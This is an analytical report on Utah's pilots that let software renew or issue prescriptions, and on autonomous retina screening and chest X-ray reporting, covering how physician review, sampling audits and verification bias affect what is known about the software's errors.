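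Tuning the software could invalidate some of the phase one results. Suppose Doctronic relaxes its thresholds so that the software recommends renewal for all 87 of those requests, but also for 20 of the 193 that were rightly escalated. That would add 20 unsuitable recommendations per 1,000 requests, almost as many as the 22 that neither doctor accepted. A doctor might catch them in phase one, but most would reach patients without review in phase three. The agreement does not require Doctronic to return to phase one after changing its software.

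The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. That is hard to reconcile with the cost of a doctor's time. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and once doctors no longer approve every renewal in advance, escalated cases will be among the few that still need a doctor immediately.

### Doctors on the payroll and pharmacists outside it

The 91 percent figure comes from doctors who work for Doctronic, and the company needs a high figure. They do not appear to have approved everything, since they questioned about one recommendation in eleven and called almost a third of the escalations overcautious. But calling escalations overcautious also helps the company, because it supports letting the software approve more. The data cannot show whether doctors with no tie to Doctronic would have made the same judgments.

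Pharmacists are the only people outside Doctronic who handle every approved renewal. The agreement requires the company to tell them which renewals came from its AI system and to give them a direct way to refer doubtful ones to its doctors.

If a pharmacist sees that the woman on apixaban has just bought ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, the pharmacist can send the renewal back. But it goes to a Doctronic doctor, who may have approved it the first time. The doctor who originally prescribed the apixaban may be a better person to ask. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the service collects that doctor's details and can give them to a pharmacist on request.

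The state asks pharmacists to do little beyond their usual work, and says it designs the pilots to change that work as little as possible. Some pharmacists have told the state that the system is convenient when a prescription has run out, since before the pilot they would often have had to contact the clinic themselves. A pharmacist who wants to avoid that call has a reason to accept the renewal as it is.

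The label could also mislead pharmacists, because the agreement requires Doctronic to mark a renewal as coming from AI but not to state whether a doctor approved it first. After months in which doctors have approved every renewal first, pharmacists may not notice when doctors stop doing so for blood pressure drugs but continue for antidepressants.

From phase two, Doctronic is to report how often pharmacists escalate a renewal. A low rate could mean that the renewals are sound or that pharmacists aren't checking them closely. The state could interpret the rate better if it knew how often the same pharmacies query renewals from ordinary clinics. A much lower rate for AI renewals would be a reason to check whether pharmacists were relying on the software.

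### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted the board, and argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office had adopted many of their suggestions. The department also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

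The reply resolves the objection only for phase one. In later phases, patients will receive drugs before any doctor has looked at their case, and there the department relied on the state's power to modify or cancel the pilot if it proves unsafe. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the board wanted doctors to settle whether the design was safe before patients used it, while the state wanted to learn that from the pilot, with doctors checking the early cases.

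Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board and doubted that even phase one is safe. It warned that a doctor's review can become "rubber-stamp approval" when an employer values speed. In the five-month data, doctors questioned 9 percent of the software's recommendations, which is some evidence against this, but the data do not show how carefully they read the other 91 percent. Public Citizen wants medical boards to demand records of when doctors intervene and what information the software used, which would help show how careful the reviews are.

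Relations between the board and the office have since improved. They have set up a joint working group, and the office now presents new proposals to the group before approval, including those for later pilots such as acne treatment. Under the agreement, the board was already due to see the results of Doctronic's benchmarks. When Perrone wrote about the renewal pilot in July, none of the five specialists overseeing it was a doctor.

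### Liability, and who will evaluate the results

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published a more detailed critique in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises it. Mello accepts that the pilot has meaningful safeguards and that people struggle to get prescriptions renewed. She is concerned that evidence from before the launch was limited, that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. She also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, which may reveal other problems.

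The state has since acted on some of this. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined Doctronic's terms, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a patient bled after a wrong apixaban renewal, Doctronic might have argued that the cap applied to their claim. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides now list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The office also says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves.

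The responsibility of the doctor named on the prescription is less clear. The licensing division has agreed not to pursue doctors who only lend their names to the software's renewals, although the office describes the doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says that licensing standards have not changed. An injured patient could still sue, but the state has given up its own means of disciplining a doctor who, in phase three, may never have seen the renewal.

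The agreement also partly addresses the concern about check-ups by limiting how many renewals patients may receive before they have to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The limit depends on the drug and the accepted standard of care, so it is hard to predict how often patients will see a clinician.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit, Becker's Hospital Review reports. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Some legal scholars cited by Public Citizen argue that software that makes treatment decisions by itself is probably a medical device and needs federal scrutiny. Utah's agreement waives only state rules, so it would not protect Doctronic if the FDA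 agreed. For now, the state is the only government body closely supervising the software.

An outside security test found weaknesses that the office considers unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office's published answers from October 2026 do not report results from the pilot's independent evaluation. That month, the office announced agreements with two large health systems, and officials promised that outside evaluators would help oversee the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

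The state has not described the evaluation's scope in detail, though the State of Utah slides mention "third-party validation of reported data". Checking Doctronic's figures against its logs would show only whether the company had counted correctly. The evaluators would have to review a random sample of approved renewals themselves, with access to the patients' health records, to learn whether the company's doctors were right to agree with the software.

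## First prescriptions in Utah and the step from approval to sampling

Doctronic's software can only renew a drug that a clinician once chose. Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne have been able to get a first prescription that software chose. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs this one-year pilot under an agreement with the state. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. If the pilot goes well, doctors will later review prescriptions only after they go out, and eventually read as few as a tenth of them. The state has published conditions for these steps, so readers can work out how much anyone will know about the software's errors when doctors stop approving its prescriptions.

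### From a face scan to a prescription

A Utah patient with acne pays about $5 a month for Nolla's app and answers a medical questionnaire, which takes 10 to 15 minutes according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The patient then photographs their face from five angles. The software rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne from clear to severe, HealthDay (2026) reports. It uses the score and the questionnaire answers to pick a treatment from a list of eight medicines, then sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

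All eight drugs are topical, which means they go on the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy names three of them: the antibiotic clindamycin, azelaic acid, and tretinoin, which is related to vitamin A. The software may not order tablets, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block some patients or send them to a doctor. They apply to patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drug. They also apply if the software scores the acne above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale on which 4 usually means severe. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds a weakened immune system to the list.

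A hard stop works only if the patient answers correctly and the software reads the photographs correctly. If the man has rosacea, which can look like acne, he may pass every rule and receive tretinoin, which may irritate his skin further. With a renewal, a clinician has at least made a diagnosis earlier, but for a first prescription the software makes it. The office accepts that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one.

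The main argument for the pilot is access. According to Nolla's own figures, reported in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, only about 10 percent of Utahns with active acne ever see a dermatologist, the average wait is 61 days and 11 counties have no dermatologist. Price is also a barrier, since a visit typically costs $150 to $300. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says software that practises medicine on its own should meet the same very high standards as humans, and he doubts that it can.

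Patients could get better access even if a doctor approved each prescription from the photographs and answers, as two doctors do now. At three minutes each, 2,000 prescriptions would take one doctor 100 hours, which is expensive for a service that charges $5 a month. The pilot therefore tests whether patients stay safe when the company saves that cost by letting software prescribe alone.

### Who reviews the prescriptions

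| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians licensed in Utah approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 400 | Physicians review every case weekly, after the software has sent the prescription |
| Three | Everyone after that | Physicians review at least 10 percent of cases each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

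Accounts of the stages differ. HealthDay and KDXU mention one physician in stage one, but the state's published answers list two. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed agreements, also lists two. KDXU also describes daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts stage two at about 500 patients. The state signed the agreement, so its account is the safest guide to the number of doctors and the timing of reviews.

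Nolla can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of the software's prescriptions and the software misses no hard stops. The office must then approve the move. It says the record must cover "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless repeat prescriptions count. A severe adverse event would send every prescription back to doctors for approval.

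Neither the state's answers nor Holland & Knight's summary mentions a minimum length for each stage. Acne creams often take two or three months to work. If 100 patients sign up within two weeks, Nolla could meet the 95 percent condition before anyone knows whether the treatment helped them.

When two doctors review each prescription, agreement could mean that both accept it or that at least one does. Holland & Knight refers to "the reviewing physician's determinations", in the singular. Suppose each doctor agrees with 97 percent of prescriptions, and their disagreements are unrelated. Both doctors would then agree with about 94 percent, too few to meet the 95 percent condition, while at least one would agree with 99.9 percent. Doctronic's 97 percent figure counted a renewal as sound if either doctor accepted it. If Nolla may do the same, the condition will be easy to meet.

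The second doctor makes patients safer. If each doctor independently catches 40 percent of wrong prescriptions, together they catch 64 percent. The gain is smaller if both miss the same errors, which is likely when they judge a rash from the same photographs, or if the second checks less carefully because the first has already approved the prescription.

HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the state's medical licensing board before getting approval, and that as a result a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This physician appears to supervise the process rather than approve each prescription. The arrangement partly answers the objection that the company's own doctors produce the evidence in Doctronic's pilot. The state calls Nolla's two reviewers "independent" but does not say whether they are independent of the company or of each other.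 If the reviewers work for Nolla, the board's physician may be the only person in the review with no stake in a high agreement rate. That physician could usefully reread a random sample of approved cases without seeing the software's choice or the reviewers' verdicts.

### August AI, Expect Fitness and the level of agreement

Utah announced two other pilots on the same day as Nolla's. August AI renews existing prescriptions for adults in stable condition, much as Doctronic does, and also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness treats women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic floor problems after childbirth. Its software assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

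An earlier agreement, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires higher agreement there than it does for acne:

| Pilot | What the software decides | Review at first | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Diagnosis and first prescription for acne | Two physicians approve every prescription | At least 95 percent agreement, no missed hard stop, state approval |
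| August AI | Renewals of long-term medicines | A licensed prescriber approves every renewal | Performance benchmarks and written approval |
| Expect Fitness | Diagnosis codes and exercise plans | A licensed physical therapist reviews every plan | Performance benchmarks and written approval |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | A physician approves the first 250 requests | Over 98 percent agreement, then over 99 percent in the next 1,000 |

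Legion's software passes if its doctors disagree with it at most four times in the first 250 requests and at most nine times in the next 1,000. Nolla's passes with at most five disagreements in 100 requests. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would fail both companies' tests.

A stricter test for psychiatric drugs makes sense, because renewing an antidepressant for someone who is becoming manic can do far more harm than prescribing the wrong cream. But a very high threshold can also make the evidence worse. If two careful doctors would agree on only 95 percent of renewals, software can hardly reach 99 percent unless the reviewers see its answer first and defer to it. The company then has a reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree with the software. Nolla's rule on hard stops suggests a better design. It would tolerate some disagreement over treatment choices that don't endanger the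 patient, such as whether to start with azelaic acid or clindamycin, but almost none over dangerous errors, such as missing a pregnancy.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose doctors read Nolla's first 100 cases and find no harmful errors. If 3 percent of prescriptions were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, so this result cannot rule out a rate slightly below 3 percent.

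The same reasoning works for any number of cases. If the harmful error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence range:

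| Cases with no harmful error | Upper limit on the true rate | Harmful prescriptions per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's stage one) | 3 percent | 300 |
| 250 (Legion's first phase) | 1.2 percent | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6 percent | 60 |
| 1,000 (Legion's second phase) | 0.3 percent | 30 |

The limits are the highest error rates consistent with the data, and the actual rate for acne creams may be far lower. But if the state wants evidence that fewer than one prescription in 1,000 is harmful, it needs about 3,000 reviewed cases without a harmful prescription, six times as many as doctors will have reviewed when sampling begins.

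The agreement rate is similarly uncertain. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent, so luck plays a part in which software advances. Software with a long-run rate of 92 percent has about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and software with a rate of 96 percent has about a 21 percent chance of falling short. In stage two, 380 agreements in 400 cases would narrow the range to about 92 to 97 percent.

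Nolla's own evidence may reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and according to NDTV Profit, the company claims its system agreed with doctors more than 96 percent of the time in internal tests. A large test can measure agreement precisely, but it helps the state only if the test cases resemble real patients, who photograph themselves in poor light and forget what medicines they take, and if the doctors did not see the software's answer before giving their own.

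The first 100 patients test the condition on hard stops only weakly, because only patients with a reason for exclusion can show whether the software stops them. If ten of the 100 should trigger a hard stop and the software stops all ten, it could still miss up to 26 percent of such patients in the long run. The same problem applies to any small group. For example, redness can be harder to see on dark skin, and if only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, ten correct prescriptions provide equally little assurance for that group.

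Invented patients are a better way to test the hard stops. A tester could write 1,000 questionnaires in which a woman reveals a pregnancy in different ways, such as ticking the box, listing prenatal vitamins among her medicines, or giving contradictory answers. If the software stopped all 1,000, its rate of missed pregnancies would probably be below 0.3 percent for answers of that kind. Such a test does not help if a patient does not know she is pregnant. The office says outside technical firms and academic health organisations will stress-test the pilots' guardrails, but it does not say how many cases they will use or whether they must finish before a pilot advances.

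All these limits assume that the doctors recognise every harmful error they read and that errors are independent, meaning that one error does not make another more likely. But software errors often come in groups. If the model misreads photographs from one brand of phone, the first 100 patients may include nobody who uses that brand, and a later advertising campaign may bring in hundreds who do.

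### What a monthly sample finds

Suppose Nolla later issues 2,000 prescriptions a month, two of them harmful, and doctors read a random 10 percent. In about 81 percent of months (0.9 × 0.9), the doctors read neither harmful prescription. Over a year, 24 patients receive a harmful prescription, and the doctors have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of reading at least one of those prescriptions.

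Even so, the sample contains on average only 2.4 of the 24 harmful prescriptions, and nobody reads the other 21 or 22. It takes four months before the doctors are more likely than not to have seen one, and by then eight patients have received the wrong treatment. If the doctors recognise 40 percent of the errors they read, the chance of finding at least one in a year falls from 92 to about 62 percent.

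A sample is much better at catching faults that affect many patients. If a software change raises the number of harmful prescriptions from two to 40 a month, a 10 percent sample will include at least one 98 or 99 percent of the time, and about four on average. By then 40 people may be using the wrong medicine, but the company can stop the fault before it reaches several hundred.

These calculations depend mainly on the number of cases doctors read, not the percentage. With 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample gives 2,400 reviewed cases in a year, and if none had errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.13 percent. With 50 a month, the same rule gives 60 cases a year and a limit of about 5 percent. Utah could avoid this by requiring doctors to review 10 percent of cases or a fixed number, such as 100 a month, whichever is greater. Doctors at a service with fewer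 than 100 cases a month would then read every case, which would be manageable at that volume.

The arithmetic also holds only if the sample is random. The state describes Legion's later reviews as "monthly randomized sampling", but the published terms for Nolla specify only a minimum share. If the company may choose which cases doctors read, it could favor clear photographs and simple histories, perhaps unintentionally. To avoid this, the state or the board's physician could simply draw the case numbers after the month ends.

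Even a random sample of prescriptions leaves out the patients the software refused. A woman whose moderate acne the software scores as severe gets no prescription, so her case can't be in the 10 percent that doctors sample. Like patients in the state's other active pilots, she can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a doctor at any hour. Nolla's reports to the state include escalation rates and logs of hard stops, which would show an auditor how many patients the software turned away but not whether those decisions were correct.

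### What an audit needs once approval ends

Retrospective review limits harm only if someone finds the error soon, the patient can still benefit from the correction, and the company acts on what the reviewers found. The published terms for Nolla cover some of what this requires:

| What an audit needs | What Nolla's published terms contain |
|---|---|
| A short delay before review | Weekly review in stage two, monthly review of a sample in stage three |
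| Treatments that patients can stop | Topical medicines only |
| A way to reach affected patients | Messages to a doctor in the app, but no stated duty to trace similar cases |
| Reports of side effects | Severe events within 24 hours, and complaints in regular reports |
| A rule for halting | A severe event, critical failure or data breach restores approval of every prescription |
| New checks after a model update | None stated |

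Later review is acceptable largely because the condition being treated is acne. According to HealthDay, the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If a doctor finds on Friday that Monday's prescription was a poor choice, the patient can stop using the cream, and the skin will usually recover. But doctors generally advise against tretinoin during pregnancy, and if the software underestimates how severe the acne is, it can leave permanent scars while the patient waits for a weak treatment to work.

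Fadul told KSL that Nolla is exploring birth control and that he would like to offer the acne service from the age of 13. Pills that contain oestrogen slightly raise the risk of blood clots and strokes, and stopping the pill after a stroke does not undo the stroke. A good record with acne creams would be some evidence of the quality of Nolla's engineering and of how promptly its doctors review cases. It would not justify retrospective review for a drug whose rare harms are permanent, because the acne pilot's safety depends so heavily on the creams themselves.

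Patient reports can reveal harm sooner than the 10 percent sample. In the example with two harmful prescriptions a month, if each harmed patient has a one-in-four chance of reporting the problem, the company has a 44 percent chance of hearing about at least one within a month, compared with a 19 percent chance of finding one through the sample. Nolla has patients check in every week, according to KSL, and sends those who are not improving to a clinician, so it is better placed to hear about side effects than a service that waits for complaints. These reports miss patients who stop opening the app. Someone should contact a random group of them, since they may have stopped because their skin got worse.

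Side-effect reports and sampled review complement each other because they detect different errors. Doctors rely on patients to report symptoms such as burning skin, but patients usually cannot tell that another medicine would have worked better. A doctor reading the file might notice that.

Cybernews reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, but the state's own answers limit this deadline to severe ones. If the deadline covers only severe events, the company will usually be the first to decide which events count as severe. An outside auditor could check those judgements by reading the complaints as patients wrote them, including the ones the company considered minor.

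Once reviewers find an error, they need to know who else it affected. If the software prescribed clindamycin to a woman who had listed an allergy to a closely related antibiotic, the company should search its records for every patient with the same allergy and write to them that day. The app makes this easy, but the published terms do not require it. The outside organisations that audit the pilot will see only "de-identified decision logs", so they will have to ask Nolla to identify and warn the patients. US privacy rules treat full-face photographs as identifying information, so the logs may leave them out. If they do, the auditors will also be unable to judge whether the software scored the acne correctly, and the rest of the prescription depends on that score.

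The rule for halting is one of the stronger parts of the agreement. After a severe event, every prescription needs approval again, and no one first has to prove that the software caused the event. In its answers, the office applies this rule to the pilots that diagnose and treat, Nolla and Expect Fitness. For the renewal pilots, Doctronic, Legion and August AI, it mentions monthly reports, state audits and the power to end an agreement, but no automatic pause, although these companies renew drugs that can do more serious harm than acne creams.

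The rule does not clearly cover a gradual decline. Suppose doctors in stage three read 200 cases a month and normally disagree with 5 percent, or about ten. Chance alone would produce a month with 20 or more disagreements well under 1 percent of the time. The published terms do not state whether such a month would send the pilot back to stage two. The state could decide in advance how many disagreements would do so, so that nobody has to argue over the number while a company is losing money from the pause.

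The most serious gap is model updates, because evidence from stage one applies only to the version of the software that the doctors reviewed. If Nolla changes its model every month and doctors read 200 cases a month, each version has at most 200 live cases. Even if the doctors find no errors in those cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.5 percent. The 2,400 cases from a full year can support a limit of 0.13 percent only if the software has stayed essentially the same. The State of Utah slides for the licensing board mention checks for model drift, a decline in accuracy as conditions change, but only among long-term ideas for regulation.

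After a small correction, Nolla could run the photographs and answers from its first 500 patients through the new version and compare the prescriptions with the old ones, instead of repeating stage one. If 15 of the 500 changed, doctors would read those 15 first and decide which version was right. They would also need to read some of the unchanged cases, because both versions may make the same error. For a larger change, such as a new model for reading photographs, the state could require doctors to approve another 100 prescriptions in advance. If two doctors each spent three minutes per case, that would take ten hours in total.

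## Eye screening and chest X-rays that no doctor reads

Utah's acne software still needs two doctors to approve each prescription, but software that screens photographs of the retina has given American patients results without a doctor's approval since 2018. In 2022, a program that reports some chest X-rays as normal gained European certification to do so without a doctor's approval. Both are classifiers rather than agents. Researchers have had years to measure how often these programs miss disease, but a clinic that looks only at its own records will usually get that rate wrong.

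### The retina trial of 2017

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness if treatment comes too late. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The trial tested IDx-DR, a system that lets a primary care clinic do the screening itself.

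A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. The software rejects poor images and prompts staff to retake them. It then searches for signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist. The others go home, and US guidelines recommend another check in a year.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a long-standing reference laboratory for such trials, graded the wider photographs by majority vote without seeing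 the software's results. They graded photographs of patients the software had cleared as well as those it had flagged.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2 percent and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA, which were 85 and 82.5 percent. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

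The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. Missing data are a bigger source of uncertainty, because 40 patients had no complete grade from Wisconsin. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. Most of the cases the software missed were less severe. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

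### Retina screening outside the trial

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Wide use does not show that it still performs as well as it did in the trial. A 2023 study of US health systems by Goldstein and colleagues, summarised in *Investigation into Application of AI and Telemedicine in Rural Communities*, mainly measured how many examinations each centre completed per month.

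*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), a German study, tested the system's accuracy on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital. Ophthalmologists were due to examine every patient's dilated eyes two days later, whatever the software had reported, and nearly all patients had that examination.

Only 63.4 percent of the patients got a result from the software. Staff could not take usable photographs of 10.5 percent, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1 percent. In the American trial, 96.1 percent of patients with a complete expert grade got a result, but staff could retake photographs and use drops to widen the pupils. The German researchers allowed neither once the images had gone to the software, because they wanted to test quick screening without an eye doctor.

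The patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one, and half of the 16 patients with documented swelling at the centre of the left retina had no full set of images. An audit that covers only completed screenings would leave out the patients without a result, so auditors also need to check whether the clinic sent those patients to a specialist.

Among patients with a result, the software underestimated disease severity in 4.8 percent and overestimated it in 41.0 percent. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimation the safer error, which is usually true for the individual patient. But unnecessary referrals also take up appointments that someone with serious disease may need.

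A measured error rate depends partly on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for retinopathy, describes a Dutch evaluation in which three specialists graded the same patients under two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91 percent under one set and 68 percent under the other. A hospital that compares its own audit with the American trial therefore has to use the trial's criteria.

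### How ChestLink came to sign reports

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, examines chest X-rays and issues a final report when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal. A radiologist reads all the other X-rays. MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays* (2022) announced ChestLink's CE mark, which permits sale in the European Economic Area. It is certified as a class IIb device, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices.

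Oxipit says it introduces its software at a hospital in three steps. First, the software analyses up to a couple of years of the hospital's old X-rays and reports to estimate how many X-rays it could clear and where its findings differ from the radiologists'. It then runs in the background while radiologists continue to read every X-ray, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital examine the mismatches. Finally, it signs reports itself, with periodic audits, and the hospital can trace each case on a dashboard.

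The background step resembles the early phase of Utah's pilots, except that a radiologist who does not see ChestLink's conclusion has to reach one independently. A Utah doctor decides whether to accept the software's proposal, so agreement may reflect deference to the software.

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands began working with Oxipit on automated reports in 2018. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, full automation proved premature because the software could not easily take the patient's clinical context into account. The hospital turned instead to sorting X-rays into normal and abnormal.

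The best independent evidence is a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, in which Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists classified every X-ray, including those the software cleared, and found 1,100 abnormal, including 617 that were critically abnormal.

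ChestLink failed to flag ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. Only one of the ten was critical, and it showed a faint sign of pneumonia. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3 percent of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5 percent of the critical ones. That comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, since a radiologist may leave a harmless, long-standing change out of a report. A radiologist also still has to read the X-rays that ChestLink flags and may miss the problem, so the hospital as a whole would detect fewer than 99.1 percent of abnormalities.

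The software achieved this sensitivity by clearing few X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8 percent of all X-rays in the study. It also cleared the ten abnormal ones it missed, so one in 13 of the X-rays it called normal was abnormal. Some of the ten errors may have been trivial, because the study counted even chronic changes as abnormal. Still, a patient who has just received a normal report can learn little from a sensitivity of 99 percent, because the chance that the report is wrong also depends on how common abnormalities are. Nearly three-quarters of the patients in this study had one.

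In April 2026 the Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) finished buying Oxipit and took over ChestLink. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the company offers ChestLink for adult X-rays, chiefly to hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous version. Sectra sells it in Europe and is seeking approval elsewhere.

The UK does not yet allow AI to report chest X-rays on its own. Its radiation rules require a human to sign every X-ray report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They argue for changing the rules carefully, partly because about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

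### Why a clinic's own records hide the misses

In ordinary use, a clinic learns whether the software was right mainly about the patients it refers. Suppose a retina program with a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 870 | 837 | 1,707 |
| Sent home | 130 | 8,163 | 8,293 |

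The specialists examine the 1,707 people in the top row and confirm disease in 870, but nobody examines the 8,293 in the bottom row. If 13 of the 130 missed patients later return with failing sight, the clinic knows of 883 people with the disease, 870 of whom the software flagged. The software's sensitivity then appears to be 98.5 percent, when it is actually 87 percent.

Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the examination that would show whether the test was right. Medicare's trial has the same problem with approvals that no clinician reads. In screening, though, the unchecked errors leave patients untreated.

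Studying the referrals more closely will not correct the bias, because they don't include the missed patients. Suppose the software's sensitivity falls to 70 percent, so that it misses 300 people instead of 130. Referrals fall from 1,707 to 1,537, and specialists confirm disease in 46 percent of them instead of 51 percent, which a manager could easily take to mean that this year's patients were healthier.

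Experts can estimate how many cases the software missed by re-reading some of the negatives. If they examine a random 500 of the 8,293, they should find about eight people with the disease (500 × 130 ÷ 8,293). Eight in 500 is 1.6 percent, which suggests about 133 missed cases among all the negatives. Adding these to the 870 confirmed cases gives an estimated sensitivity of 870 ÷ 1,003, or 87 percent. If the software's sensitivity had fallen to 70 percent, a random 500 negatives would contain about 18 missed cases.

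The estimate is rough because it is based on only eight cases. The true number of missed patients could plausibly be from about 57 to 260, which puts the sensitivity between 77 and 94 percent. Re-reading 2,000 negatives would narrow the range to roughly 83 to 91 percent. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for Utah's prescriptions, except that the auditor needs to combine the sample with the results of the referrals.

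Auditors need larger samples to find rarer errors. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays in a study at University Hospital Birmingham. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 cases that the software called normal, and the researchers judged 15 of these clinically significant, about 0.15 percent of the number cleared. At that rate, a random re-read of 500 cleared X-rays has an almost even chance of finding no clinically significant misses.

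### When researchers check only the disagreements

Verification bias also affects published studies, including some of ChestLink. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran the software on 10,000 X-rays from Finnish primary care. When ChestLink classified an X-ray as normal but the original radiologist had not, two other radiologists reread it and settled the diagnosis. They did not reread the X-rays that ChestLink and the original radiologist had both classified as normal.

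This procedure could only reduce the number of errors counted against ChestLink. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports that the original radiologists called 4,451 of the 9,579 eligible X-rays normal and that the rereading raised this to 4,644, so a net 193 apparent misses became correct results. Many of those corrections may be right, but a tumour that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would still count as a success. The reported sensitivity of 99.8 percent is best treated as an upper estimate. One of the researchers also worked for Oxipit.

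The Birmingham study has the same limitation, because it compared the software with clinicians' existing reports. In the Danish study, such reports missed more than a quarter of abnormal X-rays. Not all of those errors would matter to a patient, but they show that a clinician's report is a weak standard for declaring an X-ray normal.

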